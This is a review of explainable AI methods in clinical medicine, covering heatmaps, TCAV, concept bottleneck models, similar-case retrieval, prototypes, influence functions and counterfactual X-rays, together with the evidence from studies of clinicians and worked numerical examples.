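Clinicians rate feature-based explanations much more highly than these results suggest. Ud Din and colleagues cite a survey by Karagoz and colleagues (2024) in which 97 clinicians gave Grad-CAM maps of chest radiographs high marks for understandability and trust. They also cite a study by Sümer and colleagues (2025) in which 31 clinical geneticists gave similarly favourable ratings to heatmaps on photographs of faces. Radiologists who read prostate scans, however, complained that the highlights were in the wrong places.

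In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, ten nuclear medicine radiologists judged how far lung cancer had spread, with help from a simulated AI system. They said they would be more willing to adopt the system if it came with feature scores, explanations in terms of medical concepts, or a general description of the algorithm than if it were a black box. Because each of these explanations raised their stated willingness to adopt the system, the ratings are little use for choosing between them.

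Users can give heatmaps good ratings even when the heatmaps don't improve their accuracy. Several neurosurgeons in Jin, Fatehi and colleagues' study valued the heatmap as a way to find easily missed lesions or to cross-check the AI, and they were more likely to ask for it when the AI disagreed with them. But 23 of the 35 wanted an explanation for fewer than three scans in ten, five never wanted one, and three wanted one every time. A heatmap that surgeons can open on request may be worth having even if it changes few diagnoses.

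Users' ratings of an explanation are a poor guide to how much they use it, though. Among the intensive care physicians, an explanation's usefulness score did not correlate with how often they had looked at it. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, a later study of chest radiographs, points out that neither ratings nor final decisions can show whether someone went back to the image to check the AI's claim.

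Summary counts can make the evidence on accuracy look better than it is. In the imaging review, 23 of the 34 studies that measured clinical decisions reported a positive effect. One example is the neurosurgeons' rise in accuracy from 82.5% to 88.5%, of which 5.2 points came from the prediction and 0.8 from the heatmap. A hospital that already has the prediction should expect a gain closer to 0.8 points from adding the heatmap.

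## Concept-based explanations: reasoning in medical terms

A concept-based explanation names what the network found in a scan, such as "dead tissue", while a heatmap only marks the location. The network's input is pixels, so developers need another way to get the concepts. They can search for a concept inside a trained network, using a method such as TCAV, or build a concept bottleneck model, which must estimate the concepts before making a prediction. Clinicians can correct a concept in a bottleneck model and get a new prediction, while TCAV only describes the network as it is.

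### TCAV: finding a concept inside a trained network

Been Kim and colleagues introduced TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) in 2018. Each layer of a neural network turns an image into a list of numbers, called activations. TCAV looks for a direction in those numbers that corresponds to a concept, then checks whether moving in that direction raises the score for a diagnosis:

1. Someone collects images that show the concept, such as a polyp in the bowel, and images that do not.
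2. The program runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one layer.
3. It fits a linear classifier that separates the two sets. The classifier's coefficients form a vector, v, which points towards the images that show the concept.
4. For each image of interest, it calculates how the diagnosis score would change if the activations moved a tiny step along v.
5. It reports the share of images for which the score would rise.

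The calculation in step 4 is a directional derivative. In a simplified version of the notation used by Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, it is:

S(x) = ∇s(h(x)) · v

Here h(x) is the list of activations for image x, and s is the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the diagnosis score. The gradient ∇s gives the rate at which the score changes with each activation. The TCAV score is then:

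TCAV = (number of images with S(x) > 0) ÷ (number of images)

Suppose a layer has only two activations and the direction for "polyp" is v = (0.6, 0.8). For one image the gradient is (2, −1), so S = 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, and a little more "polyp" would raise the score for disease. For another image the gradient is (1, −1), so S = −0.2, and a little more "polyp" would lower the score. If 80 of 100 images have a positive S, like the first, the TCAV score is 0.8.

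The TCAV score measures how often a concept raises the prediction, but not by how much. A concept with a sensitivity of S = 0.001 in every image scores 1, the same as a concept with S = 5 in every image. TCAV is also a global method, so a score of 0.8 describes a group of images and provides little information about an individual patient.

The direction depends on the choice of example images, so researchers repeat the procedure with different sets and discard concepts whose scores could be due to chance. *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection* (Storås, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) used 20 pairs of sets for each concept, with 45 images in each set. It also balanced the sets so that a surgical instrument was visible as often in the examples for "polyp" as in the counterexamples.

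### An instrument that TCAV missed

The network in that study sorted images from inside the gut into normal and abnormal. Storås and colleagues tested two concepts, polyps and instruments, on 50 images of each class. For polyps, the TCAV score was 1 for the abnormal images and 0 for the normal ones in every repetition, as a doctor would hope. For instruments, the result was not significant, which also seemed reassuring because instruments appear in both healthy and diseased patients and are not a sign of either.

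Another method, concept relevance propagation (CRP), traces a prediction back through individual neurons and draws a separate heatmap for each one. It showed instead that instruments were pushing the network towards "normal". To settle the disagreement, Storås and colleagues cut insertion tubes out of some images, pasted them into others that had none, and ran the network again.

| Images | Accuracy before pasting | Accuracy after pasting |
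|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 94.3% | 78.3% |
| Normal | 94.9% | 96.7% |

The network missed about 16 more of every 100 abnormal images after a tube was pasted into them. Some of these extra misses may have occurred because the tube hid a polyp or left unnatural edges. But accuracy on normal images rose slightly, which fits the idea that the network had learned to treat a tube as a sign of health.

A clinician who saw only the TCAV result would have concluded that instruments did not matter. The researchers suggest that a linear classifier can estimate a concept's direction badly, so that the derivative measures the wrong thing. CRP works only where a single neuron represents the concept. For anyone buying such a system, the pasting test is the most convincing of the three because it shows how the network responds when the image is changed.

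### Concept bottleneck models and clinician correction

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues gave concept bottleneck models their name in 2020. The model has two parts:

y = f(g(x))

The first part, g, takes the patient's data or image x and estimates a score for each concept. The second part, f, calculates the prediction y from those scores alone, hence the word "bottleneck".

A second invented ward model shows how this works. Its g reads the patient's record and estimates two concepts on a scale from 0 to 1. One is respiratory distress and the other is poor perfusion, meaning that too little blood is reaching the tissues. Its f adds them up and converts the total into a risk with the logistic function, 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number z into a probability:

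risk = logistic(−4 + 2 × respiratory distress + 2 × poor perfusion)

For one patient, g scores respiratory distress at 0.9 and poor perfusion at 0.8. The total is −4 + 1.8 + 1.6 = −0.6, which gives a risk of about 35%. The hospital's alert threshold is still 15%, so this patient triggers an alert.

The doctor who answers the alert finds warm hands, a strong pulse and normal urine output. The patient has been inhaling salbutamol for asthma, and this drug can raise blood lactate even when the circulation is fine. The doctor suspects that the high lactate caused the model to err, so the doctor sets poor perfusion to 0, and f recalculates.

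| Respiratory distress | Poor perfusion | Total | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 35% |
| 0.9 | 0 | −2.2 | 10% |
| 0 | 0.8 | −2.4 | 8% |
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 2% |

The risk drops to about 10% and the alert stops. Researchers call this a concept intervention. Feature scores can't be used this way, because they are a by-product of the prediction. If a doctor crossed out the lactate bar on a SHAP chart, the predicted risk would stay the same.

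A correction is only as reliable as the person making it. If the patient's circulation had really been failing and the doctor had examined them in a hurry, the same click would have silenced a justified alert. A hospital that allows corrections should probably log them and check later which ones were right.

The formula for f is short enough to read, so this half of the model is interpretable. In most real systems, g is an ordinary neural network, and nobody can see how it computed 0.8 for perfusion. The explanation therefore faithfully shows how the concepts produced the risk, but it doesn't show how the data produced the concepts.

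### How bottlenecks fail

The most obvious drawback is that people usually have to label every concept in every training case, as well as the diagnosis, to train g. A fetal ultrasound model discussed below needed 3,342 hand-labelled images. TCAV needs only a few dozen examples per concept, which is one reason researchers still use it despite its limitations.

A bottleneck can also lack a concept it needs. Suppose two patients have the same two concept scores, 0.9 and 0.8, but one has become drowsy and confused. The invented model gives both a risk of 35% because it has no concept for consciousness, and the nurse cannot express what they have noticed by correcting the existing scores. Developers can add a channel that carries unlabelled information from g to f. This may make the predictions more accurate, but part of each prediction then has no explanation.

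Concept leakage is harder to spot. It happens when concept scores carry information that has nothing to do with the concept. Suppose older patients deteriorate more often, but age is not among the concepts. If developers train g and f together to predict deterioration, g can improve the predictions by nudging the perfusion score up for older patients. An old patient and a young one with identical circulation might then get 0.8 and 0.6:

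| Patient | Respiratory distress | Poor perfusion | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 0.9 | 0.8 | 35% |
| Younger, same circulation | 0.9 | 0.6 | 27% |

A doctor reading these scores would think the older patient had worse circulation. The prediction might even be more accurate than it would be if the perfusion score reflected only perfusion, so testing the model's accuracy would not reveal the problem. Correcting the score would also remove the information about age encoded in it. In 2021, Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed that concept scores in real networks can carry this kind of extra information.

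One remedy is to train f on the clinicians' own concept labels instead of g's scores, so that f never learns to use the hidden signal. Another is to round every score to 0 or 1. Both patients would then have 1 for each concept and a risk of 50%, regardless of age. But rounding also removes the difference between mild and severe distress, which a clinician would want the model to use.

Finally, a concept can sound right even when the model has inferred it from the wrong evidence. If g had learned to infer poor perfusion from somebody having ordered a lactate test, the screen would still show "poor perfusion", and a doctor looking at a sick patient would probably accept it. Researchers rarely check for this. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical ultrasound*, a survey of published research, found that only 17 of its 387 core studies evaluated their explanations beyond displaying them.

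### Finding concepts without labelling them

Researchers have tried to avoid labelling by hand by getting software to propose the concepts. In 2023, Tuomas Oikarinen and colleagues published a "label-free" bottleneck, in which a language model lists concepts that might be relevant to each class and a second model, trained on pictures and captions, scores each image for them. This removes most of the manual work, but it also means that the score for "irregular border" may be used without a medically trained person checking that it tracks irregular borders.

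Other methods start from what the network has already learned. Storås and colleagues used prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), which groups images according to which neurons mattered for the prediction and picks a typical image for each group. It needs no predefined concepts. Among the normal images, PCX found groups in which the network relied on the insertion tube or on a small green inset showing the endoscope's position. Among the abnormal images, it separated polyps that doctors had stained blue from all the others.

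These groups come without names, so the researchers asked five gastroenterologists what each one represented. The doctors largely agreed, and recognised most groups as a medical finding, a condition or a part of the anatomy. One doctor said that computer tools often lose track of a polyp when its appearance changes during a procedure. The separate group of blue polyps was useful to the developers because it suggested that this network had the same weakness.

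Medical concepts affect one another. Poor perfusion, for example, can make a patient breathe faster. Varying one concept alone can therefore describe patients who could not exist, as can varying one feature alone. To avoid this, Bjøru and colleagues add a causal model of how the concepts influence each other. They then calculate a probability of sufficiency, which is the chance that introducing a concept would have produced a given output in cases where the concept was absent and the output was different.

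The invented bottleneck can illustrate this if we ignore the link between perfusion and breathing. In a group of patients with no perfusion problem and no alert, half have a respiratory distress score of 0.9 and half have a score of 0. Raising poor perfusion to 0.8 would move the first half from 10% to 35% and set off the alert. The second half would go from 2% to 8% and stay below the alert threshold. The probability that poor perfusion is sufficient for an alert is therefore 50% in this group. A clinician may find that easier to use than a TCAV score because it refers to the alert itself rather than to a tiny change in a hidden layer.

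However, the researchers demonstrated their framework on photographs of celebrities, and someone still has to specify the causal model. Evidence from clinicians on automatically discovered concepts is equally limited. In Ud Din and colleagues' imaging review, only the study with five gastroenterologists used CRP or PCX. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* describes concept-based explanations as largely unexplored in its field, where only 18.8% of studies included any explanation.

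### Fetal ultrasound: 46 clinicians in six hospitals

The largest test of a concept bottleneck with clinicians took place in Denmark. In *Clinical validation of explainable AI for fetal growth scans*, Bashir, Lin and colleagues (2025) built a model that assesses whether an ultrasound image is good enough to measure. Clinicians estimate a fetus's weight from the size of its head, abdomen and thigh bone, so a badly angled image will give them the wrong weight.

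The model first outlines the anatomy, then scores properties such as symmetry, how much of the image the structure fills, how clearly the landmarks show, and whether a clinician could place the measuring markers correctly. It uses those scores to determine whether the image meets the standard for its type. These concepts suit the task unusually well because international guidelines already define a good image in the same terms. The person holding the probe can also learn what to fix from a low score for symmetry.

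| Question | Who judged | Outlines | Concept scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Were they correct? | Two experts, 120 images | 83.3% | 74.2% |
| Were they useful? | 46 clinicians, 12 images each | 72.4% | 75.0% |

The experts disagreed with the concept scores about a quarter of the time, and clinicians found them unhelpful or were neutral about as often. Different people judged different images, so we cannot tell whether the useful explanations were also correct. This matters because a confident "poor symmetry" score on a symmetrical image could lead an operator to adjust a good image.

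Experts called the concept scores useful in 80.1% of their votes, obstetricians in 77.7% and trainees in 66.7%. Trainees need feedback on their images the most, although their lower rating doesn't prove that they would learn nothing from it. Participants also tended to find the feedback less useful when the image was poor, which is when an operator has the most to correct.

The model's overall accuracy was 96.3%, but that figure includes pictures of other body parts, which the model identified perfectly. When it classified a head image as meeting the standard, it was right only 57% of the time.

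Bashir and colleagues did not measure whether the feedback improved anyone's scans. Participation was voluntary, which may have attracted people who already liked the idea. The clinicians also could not change concept scores, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation. The study therefore did not test the main practical advantage of a bottleneck, and its 75% rating is for explanations that people could only look at.

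### Prostate MRI: three studies that are hard to compare

Researchers have tested both heatmaps and concept-based explanations with radiologists reading prostate scans, which seems to allow a direct comparison. Ud Din and colleagues compare two studies of feature highlighting, each with ten radiologists, with one study of interactive concept-based explanations, which had seven readers. They report that the highlighting did badly and the concepts did well, and conclude that the type of explanation matters at least as much as having one.

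Hamm, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2023) study concept-based explanations in *Interactive Explainable Deep Learning Model Informs Prostate Cancer Diagnosis at MRI*. Their model finds suspicious areas and explains its classification using features from PI-RADS, the standard five-point scale that radiologists already use to report prostate scans. The researchers developed and tested it on scans from 1,224 men, and experts confirmed 1,080 of 1,352 explanations (80%) as accurate.

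The benefit appeared in lesions with a PI-RADS score of 3, meaning the scan is inconclusive. With the system, non-expert readers rated their confidence at 4.1 out of 5, against 3.4 without it (p = 0.007), and finished 58 seconds sooner (p = 0.009). According to Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, their accuracy rose by 18% and their sensitivity, the share of real cancers they caught, by 38%. All the training scans came from one manufacturer's machines, so results on other machines may be worse.

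These gains are large, but the readers saw both a prediction and its explanation, and a prediction alone had been enough to help the neurosurgeons. To show that the PI-RADS features contributed, the researchers would have needed a group that saw the model's classification without those features.

The heatmap studies withheld the model's prediction, which Hamm's readers received. In *Why Are Explainable AI Methods for Prostate Lesion Detection Rated Poorly by Radiologists?*, Gulum, Trombley and colleagues (2024) gave each radiologist 20 scans with a map and five without, and asked whether a lesion was present. They hid the prediction to avoid biasing the radiologists. The radiologists had 12 years' experience on average, so they also had less room to improve than Hamm's non-experts.

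The ratings were also not as bad as the title suggests. Average usefulness ranged from 2.0 out of 5 for SHAP to 3.8 for BayLIME, a version of LIME that shows how certain its scores are. Seven of the nine methods scored above the midpoint of 3. Some methods raised the F1 score, which reflects both missed lesions and false alarms, by up to 20%, while SmoothGrad lowered performance. The review's summary, that radiologists reported low trust and no clinical utility, is harsher than these figures.

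The review also reports that a 2022 study by the same team found no improvement in accuracy. However, *Evaluating Uncertainty-Based Deep Learning Explanations for Prostate Lesion Detection*, another pilot on the same subject, reports the same "up to 20%" figure as the 2024 paper. The team's papers may draw on some of the same readings, so they may not be separate confirmations.

The most useful evidence for concept-based explanations in Gulum and colleagues' paper is radiologists' complaint that the maps often highlighted prostatitis, an inflammation, instead of the lesion. A patch of colour looks the same over either, so an explanation that named the finding would have exposed the mistake, or at least given the radiologist something specific to disagree with.

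### What five gastroenterologists can tell us

Ud Din and colleagues also write that the gastroenterologists in the endoscopy study explicitly preferred concept-based explanations to gradient-based ones. The study itself does not support this. The five doctors answered a questionnaire about Grad-CAM heatmaps and several concept-based displays:

| Explanation | Positive | Mixed | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
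| Grad-CAM heatmaps | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| CRP concept heatmaps | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 3 | 0 | 2 |

The five doctors preferred different explanations. One would choose Grad-CAM, and another would choose a chart of typical images and their concepts. A third wanted Grad-CAM for finding abnormalities and CRP for describing them. The fourth would combine three methods, and the fifth wanted no explanations during a procedure. Several found the CRP heatmaps too complicated for clinical use because there is one for every concept. Storås and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is ready for the clinic, though they can help developers.

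Five participants are too few to show which explanation doctors prefer. If three of the five prefer one, the true share among all gastroenterologists could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%. Small samples are better at revealing problems. If a display confuses one doctor in five, the chance that it will confuse at least one of five participants is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The three-to-two vote is therefore not worth acting on, but the complaint about complexity is.

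Ud Din and colleagues rate any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias, however well it was run, though they admit that the cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. Both the gastroenterology study and Hamm's, which had seven readers, fall below it. Hamm's 1,224 patients do not make up for the small number of readers, because they are evidence of how the model performs, not of how radiologists in general respond to it. The Danish study is stronger, with 46 clinicians, but its 549 votes on the concept scores are not independent, because the same clinicians voted repeatedly. Treating the votes as independent gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points around the 75%. If each clinician's votes were nearly all alike, the margin would be closer to 13.

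### Skin lesions in dermatologists' own terms

Dermatology suits concept-based explanations because dermatologists already diagnose melanoma from named patterns. Ud Din and colleagues list one skin study, by Gareau and colleagues (2020), among their concept bottlenecks, but it assessed only indirectly how well clinicians understood the output.

Tirtha Chanda and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, published in 2024 as *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*. Their system names the features it detects in a mole, in terms dermatologists defined, and marks where each one is. The 116 participants diagnosed lesions alone, then with an AI prediction, then with the prediction and its explanation.

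The prediction made the clinicians more accurate. Adding the explanation did not significantly improve their accuracy further, but it raised their confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the system. These results match the pattern in the neurosurgeon study of heatmaps, and they are the best reason to doubt that medical vocabulary alone makes clinicians more accurate. They are also stronger evidence than the prostate comparison, because the same people saw the same kind of prediction with and without the concepts.

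### Confidence in wrong predictions

Gallée and colleagues (2024, reviewed in Ud Din and colleagues) gave six clinicians a model that explained its predictions with concept scores and prototypes, which are typical examples the model had learned. The explanations made the clinicians more confident in both correct and incorrect predictions. The study is too small to estimate the size of this effect, and the concept scores may not be the only cause because the clinicians saw both kinds of explanation.

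The invented ward patient shows why this could happen. A doctor shown only a risk of 35% may wonder where it came from. "Respiratory distress 0.9, poor perfusion 0.8" sounds like a colleague's assessment, even if an asthma drug has falsely raised the second score. However, the doctor can check perfusion in seconds by pressing on a fingertip and watching the colour return, and there is no comparable check for a heatmap or a SHAP value. An experiment could measure which effect is stronger by planting wrong concept scores and counting how many of them clinicians correct.

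## Example-based explanations: similar cases, prototypes and counterfactuals

Doctors already learn from cases in textbooks, at conferences and from colleagues, so example-based explanations have a familiar format. Four methods choose the cases in different ways:

| Method | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Retrieval of similar cases | The past patients closest to this one |
| Prototype network | Typical cases, or parts of them, that the model compares with new ones |
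| Influence function | The training patients who most affected this prediction |
| Counterfactual search | The closest case for which the model would predict something else |

*Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) surveys versions of all four that use only real cases from the training data. Other methods generate artificial cases, as is common for image counterfactuals.

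### Finding similar patients

Most retrieval systems use k-nearest neighbours. The program measures the distance from the current patient to every past patient and shows the k closest. With two features, a simple distance is:

distance = √[(difference in respiratory rate ÷ s)² + (difference in lactate)²]

Breaths per minute and millimoles per litre are different units, so someone has to choose s, the number of breaths that count as much as one millimole of lactate. The invented ward patient has a respiratory rate of 26 and a lactate of 3.0. Suppose the hospital's records contain three past patients:

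| Past patient | Respiratory rate | Lactate | Distance if s = 4 | Distance if s = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 2.8 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| B | 28 | 3.4 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| C | 18 | 3.1 | 2.00 | 0.22 |

For patient A with s = 4, the calculation is √(0.25² + 0.2²) = 0.32. A screen with room for two patients shows A and B when s is 4, but A and C when s is 40. The model scores A and B at 21%, the same as the current patient, but scores C at 9% because C's breathing is normal. With s = 40, a clinician trying to understand an alert would therefore see a patient who would not have triggered one. Poché and colleagues warn that such examples confuse users, and that retrieval methods do not always check for them.

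Both versions of the distance are also independent of the model. If the hospital replaced its model with one that used only heart rate, the screen would show the same past patients. These cases would still provide information about the hospital's records, but not about why the model made its prediction.

Researchers have tried to fix this by measuring distance inside the model. Rich Caruana and colleagues proposed comparing the activations in a neural network's last hidden layer, so two patients are close if the network represents them similarly. Eoin Kenny and Mark Keane compared feature scores instead. In the invented model, the current patient's Shapley values are +9 for respiratory rate and +7 for lactate. A and B have the same values, so their distance from the current patient is 0. C has 0 and +4, so its distance is √(9² + 3²) ≈ 9.5. This method now places C far from the current patient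 without anyone having to choose s.

But this method would also give a distance of 0 to a patient with a respiratory rate of 45 and a lactate of 12, whom no doctor would call similar. The match is faithful to the model, which treats the two patients identically, but it is useless to someone who wants to know how patients like this one usually fare. The best cases for explaining the model can be poor for informing the doctor about the patient, so a designer has to decide which purpose the cases should serve.

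### Prototype networks

A prototype network has comparison with examples built into it. The best-known design, ProtoPNet, classifies an image in four steps:

1. During training, the network learns a set of prototypes and ties each one to a patch of a real training image.
2. It compares patches of the new image with every prototype and gives each prototype a similarity score.
3. It multiplies each similarity by a learned weight that connects the prototype to a class.
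4. It adds up the results for each class and picks the class with the highest total.

Suppose a network that estimates the age of a pregnancy has two prototypes. A new scan has a similarity of 0.9 to the first and 0.4 to the second. For the class "28 to 30 weeks", the weights are 2 and 1, so the total is 0.9 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2. For "20 to 22 weeks", the weights are 0.5 and 1.5, so the total is 1.05. The network chooses 28 to 30 weeks, and 1.8 of the 2.2 points came from the first prototype. The screen can show that prototype's image patch beside the matching part of the new scan, with the message "this looks like that".

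Real networks have many more prototypes than a clinician could look through. Nicolson and colleagues started with 65 for their pregnancy model, and the top four covered only 42% of the reasoning behind an average prediction. After they removed the weakest connections and trained the network further, four prototypes covered 80%.

The weights and totals are readable, but an ordinary neural network still calculates the similarities. If two objects are both red and round, a person may assume that the colour made them similar when the network responded to the shape. Meike Nauta and colleagues developed a check that changes one property of the image, such as its hue, and measures how far the similarity score falls. A clinician who sees two skull images side by side has the same problem, since the match could depend on the curve of the bone, the texture of the brain or the brightness of the picture.

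Developers can also choose prototypes to summarise a whole dataset. Some methods add "criticisms", which are real cases that the prototypes represent badly. For the ward model, a prototype of deterioration might be a patient with fast breathing and a high lactate, and a criticism might be a patient who deteriorated with a normal breathing rate and lactate. New staff would probably learn more from seeing both than from seeing the prototype alone.

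### Influence functions

A patient in the training data can closely resemble the current one and still have had little effect on the model. Measuring that effect directly means deleting the patient's record, retraining the model and seeing how the prediction changes. Doing this for every patient would require training the ward model in Brown and colleagues' study more than 284,000 times.

Influence functions estimate the change without retraining. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them into machine learning in 2017. The influence of training patient j on the current case is:

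influence = −∇ℓ(current)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(j)

Here ℓ is the loss, a measure of the model's error on one patient. The gradient ∇ℓ(j) describes how patient j shifts the model's weights during training. The Hessian H is a matrix that describes how sharply the error across all the training data rises as the weights move away from their trained values. The gradient ∇ℓ(current) converts the shift in the weights due to patient j into a change in the error on the current patient.

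A model with a single weight illustrates the idea. It predicts the share of past patients who deteriorated, which is two out of ten, or 20%. If deterioration is coded as 1 and recovery as 0, and the loss is squared error, the estimated effect of deleting a patient on the prediction is a tenth of the gap between the prediction and that patient's outcome.

| Deleted patient | Estimated new prediction | Prediction after retraining |
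|---|---|---|
| One who deteriorated | 20% − 8 points = 12% | 1 of 9 = 11% |
| One who recovered | 20% + 2 points = 22% | 2 of 9 = 22% |

Deleting the record of one patient who deteriorated would take the prediction below the 15% alert threshold. If that patient's outcome was recorded wrongly, every later alert would depend on the error. A developer cleaning up the data would want to know this, but a nurse answering the alert could do little with it.

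The estimates work well here because training has reached the lowest possible loss and the loss has a simple bowl shape, as the method assumes. Deep neural networks generally meet neither condition, and Samyadeep Basu and colleagues found that influence estimates for them are fragile. Juhan Bae and colleagues responded that the estimates approximate a quantity that differs from the effect of retraining but is still useful for explanation. The method also ranks patients higher if the model made large errors on them, so the most influential case may be unusual. Poché and colleagues conclude that influential cases are harder to interpret than similar ones, and that nobody has shown whether influential cases help users.

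### Searching for a counterfactual

A counterfactual search looks for the smallest change that moves the prediction across a threshold:

counterfactual = the x′ with the smallest distance(x, x′) for which h(x′) ≠ h(x)

In this formula, x is the real patient, x′ is a candidate and h is the model's decision, such as "alert" or "no alert". The sizes of the invented patient's two single-feature counterfactuals depend on the distance:

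| Change | New score | Size if s = 4 | Size if s = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory rate from 26 to 20 | 9% | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| Lactate from 3.0 to 2.0 | 11% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Which change is smallest again depends on s, so if a program shows only one counterfactual, a setting that the clinician never sees determines whether it changes breathing or lactate. It would be better to show both counterfactuals. Developers often try to change as few features as possible and to let users exclude features that nobody can change, such as age.

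Another option is to search only real patients for a counterfactual. Patient C, whose score is 9%, is the only one of the three below the threshold, so C would be the counterfactual. C's combination of values is certainly possible, but C differs from the current patient in both features and has a lower respiratory rate than the model requires for a score below the threshold. Keane and colleagues have argued that good counterfactuals of this kind are hard to find because few datasets contain a patient who is nearly identical apart from one decisive value.

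A related format, the semi-factual, shows how much an input could change without altering the decision, for example "even if the respiratory rate were 21, the model would still raise an alert". This is useful when a measurement is in doubt. If the nurse recounts and gets 22 instead of 26, the alert stands. With both a counterfactual and a semi-factual, staff can see which measurement to repeat and how large an error would change the decision.

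### Generating a counterfactual X-ray

Changing one number in a patient record is easy, but changing one pixel in an X-ray rarely produces anything a person would notice. Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *GANterfactual*, trained a pair of image generators for a network that detects pneumonia. One generator makes healthy lungs look diseased, and the other does the reverse. In shortened form, the training minimises:

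L = L_real + 10 × L_cycle + L_identity + L_counter

- L_real is high when another network can tell the generated image from a real X-ray.
- L_cycle is high when converting an image and converting it back fails to restore the original. This discourages the generators from altering the patient's ribs or heart.
- L_identity is high when a generator alters an image that already belongs to its target class.
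- L_counter is high when the pneumonia network does not assign the new image to the opposite class.

The last term links the image to the model. Without it, the generators would learn how healthy and diseased lungs differ in the data, regardless of what the pneumonia network responds to. In a test on 2,972 X-rays, the generated images changed the network's prediction 95% of the time with this term and 38% without it. The success rate with the term was nearly 100% for X-rays of normal lungs but 87% for those with pneumonia, so about one in eight attempts to remove pneumonia failed to produce a counterfactual.

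The images also exaggerate the change. L_counter is the squared difference between the network's output and complete certainty. If the network gives a converted image a 51% probability of pneumonia, the prediction has already flipped, but the penalty is still 0.49² + 0.49² = 0.48. At 70% it is 0.18, and it reaches zero only at 100%. Training therefore pushes the image well past the threshold. Mertes and colleagues chose this because they wanted changes that laypeople could see. They suggested a target closer to the threshold for expert users, but had not tested it thoroughly.

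### Counterfactuals are not treatment advice

Making the change a counterfactual describes can lower the model's score without lowering the patient's real risk. For example, a large dose of an opioid could slow the invented patient's breathing to 18 breaths a minute. The score would fall to 9% and the alert would stop, but the patient could be in more danger than before.

In Brown and colleagues' study, one of the four changes in the ward model's counterfactual was a lower amount of supplied oxygen. Patients who need extra oxygen tend to be sicker, so it makes sense for a model to use the oxygen setting as a warning sign. But a clinician who took the counterfactual as advice and turned the oxygen down would be withholding treatment from someone who needs it.

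According to Poché and colleagues, psychologists have found that counterfactuals strengthen the causal link people perceive between two things, while semi-factuals weaken it. Someone who reads a counterfactual such as "if the lactate had been 2, there would have been no alert" will therefore tend to think lactate caused the danger, although it may only be a sign of it.

The problem is smaller for loans, because the applicant wants the decision itself to change. If a lender's model would approve an applicant with £2,000 less debt, paying off that amount should lead to approval, provided that the lender keeps the same model. Changing a patient's score, however, does not help the patient survive. A hospital can reduce the risk of confusion by wording the explanation as a statement about the model, for example "with a recorded respiratory rate of 20, the score would be 9%", and by using it to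 decide which values to check.

### Unrepresentative and persuasive cases

A few similar patients are a poor guide to risk, even when the program has chosen them well. Suppose 21% of patients like the current one deteriorate, and the program shows each doctor three of them at random. About 49% of doctors (0.79³) would see three patients who recovered, and about 11% would see at least two who deteriorated, even though the risk is the same in every case. It would help to state how many of the 100 most similar patients deteriorated, as long as the hospital has 100 who are similar enough. When data are sparse, even the most similar patient may differ greatly from the current one.

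The choice of examples can also make a wrong prediction more convincing. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 members of the public to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles. Some saw only an AI prediction, while others also saw similar images, all from the predicted class. So if the AI wrongly predicted melanoma, the second group saw a set of real melanomas.

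| Help | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6% | −14.6% |
| Prediction with similar images | +10.9% | −17.0% |

The differences between the two rows are small, but they are consistent with the images making people more willing to follow the AI whether or not it was right. Examples from both classes would at least give users a chance to see that the mole looks more like the harmless ones.

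### Implausible cases and other people's records

Generated cases can be impossible. A program that adjusts blood pressure values separately might produce a systolic pressure of 70 and a diastolic of 80, although systolic pressure is by definition higher. Doctors would spot that immediately, but an artificial patch of haze on an X-ray is harder to judge, and a trainee could learn to look for a sign that no disease produces. In their 2023 survey, Poché and colleagues reported that even the newest image generators did not consistently make plausible counterfactuals. Real cases avoid this problem but differ from the patient in more ways, so a designer has to choose between a close comparison and a realistic one.

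Showing real cases can also compromise privacy, because each one comes from somebody's medical record. Removing the name may not be enough if a colleague can recognise the patient from an unusual injury, an age and a date. The risk is highest for rare diseases, where there are few similar patients and the doctor may most want to see one. Prototype networks have the same problem because their prototypes are pieces of real scans. A hospital that buys such a model may be showing its staff parts of scans from another hospital's patients.

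A system could show only a count, such as "two of the ten most similar patients deteriorated". This protects patients' privacy better, but the doctor can't judge whether those patients were similar. Generated images don't directly copy a record, though image generators can sometimes reproduce their training data closely. A hospital would need to test for that before treating the images as anonymous.

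### Counterfactual X-rays compared with heatmaps

Mertes and colleagues tested their counterfactual X-rays in a randomised experiment with 118 people recruited online, eight of whom reported experience in healthcare. One group saw counterfactuals, another saw LIME highlights, and the rest saw heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces a prediction back through a network's layers to the pixels. For each of 12 X-rays, participants used a slider to blend the original into the explanation and predicted whether the AI would diagnose pneumonia. The researchers chose the X-rays so that the AI was wrong on half of them.

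The table gives the advantage of counterfactuals over each alternative as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Advantage over LRP | Advantage over LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI's answer | 1.47 | 1.55 |
| Describing what the AI relied on | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Trust in the AI | 0.58 | Not significant (p = 0.07) |

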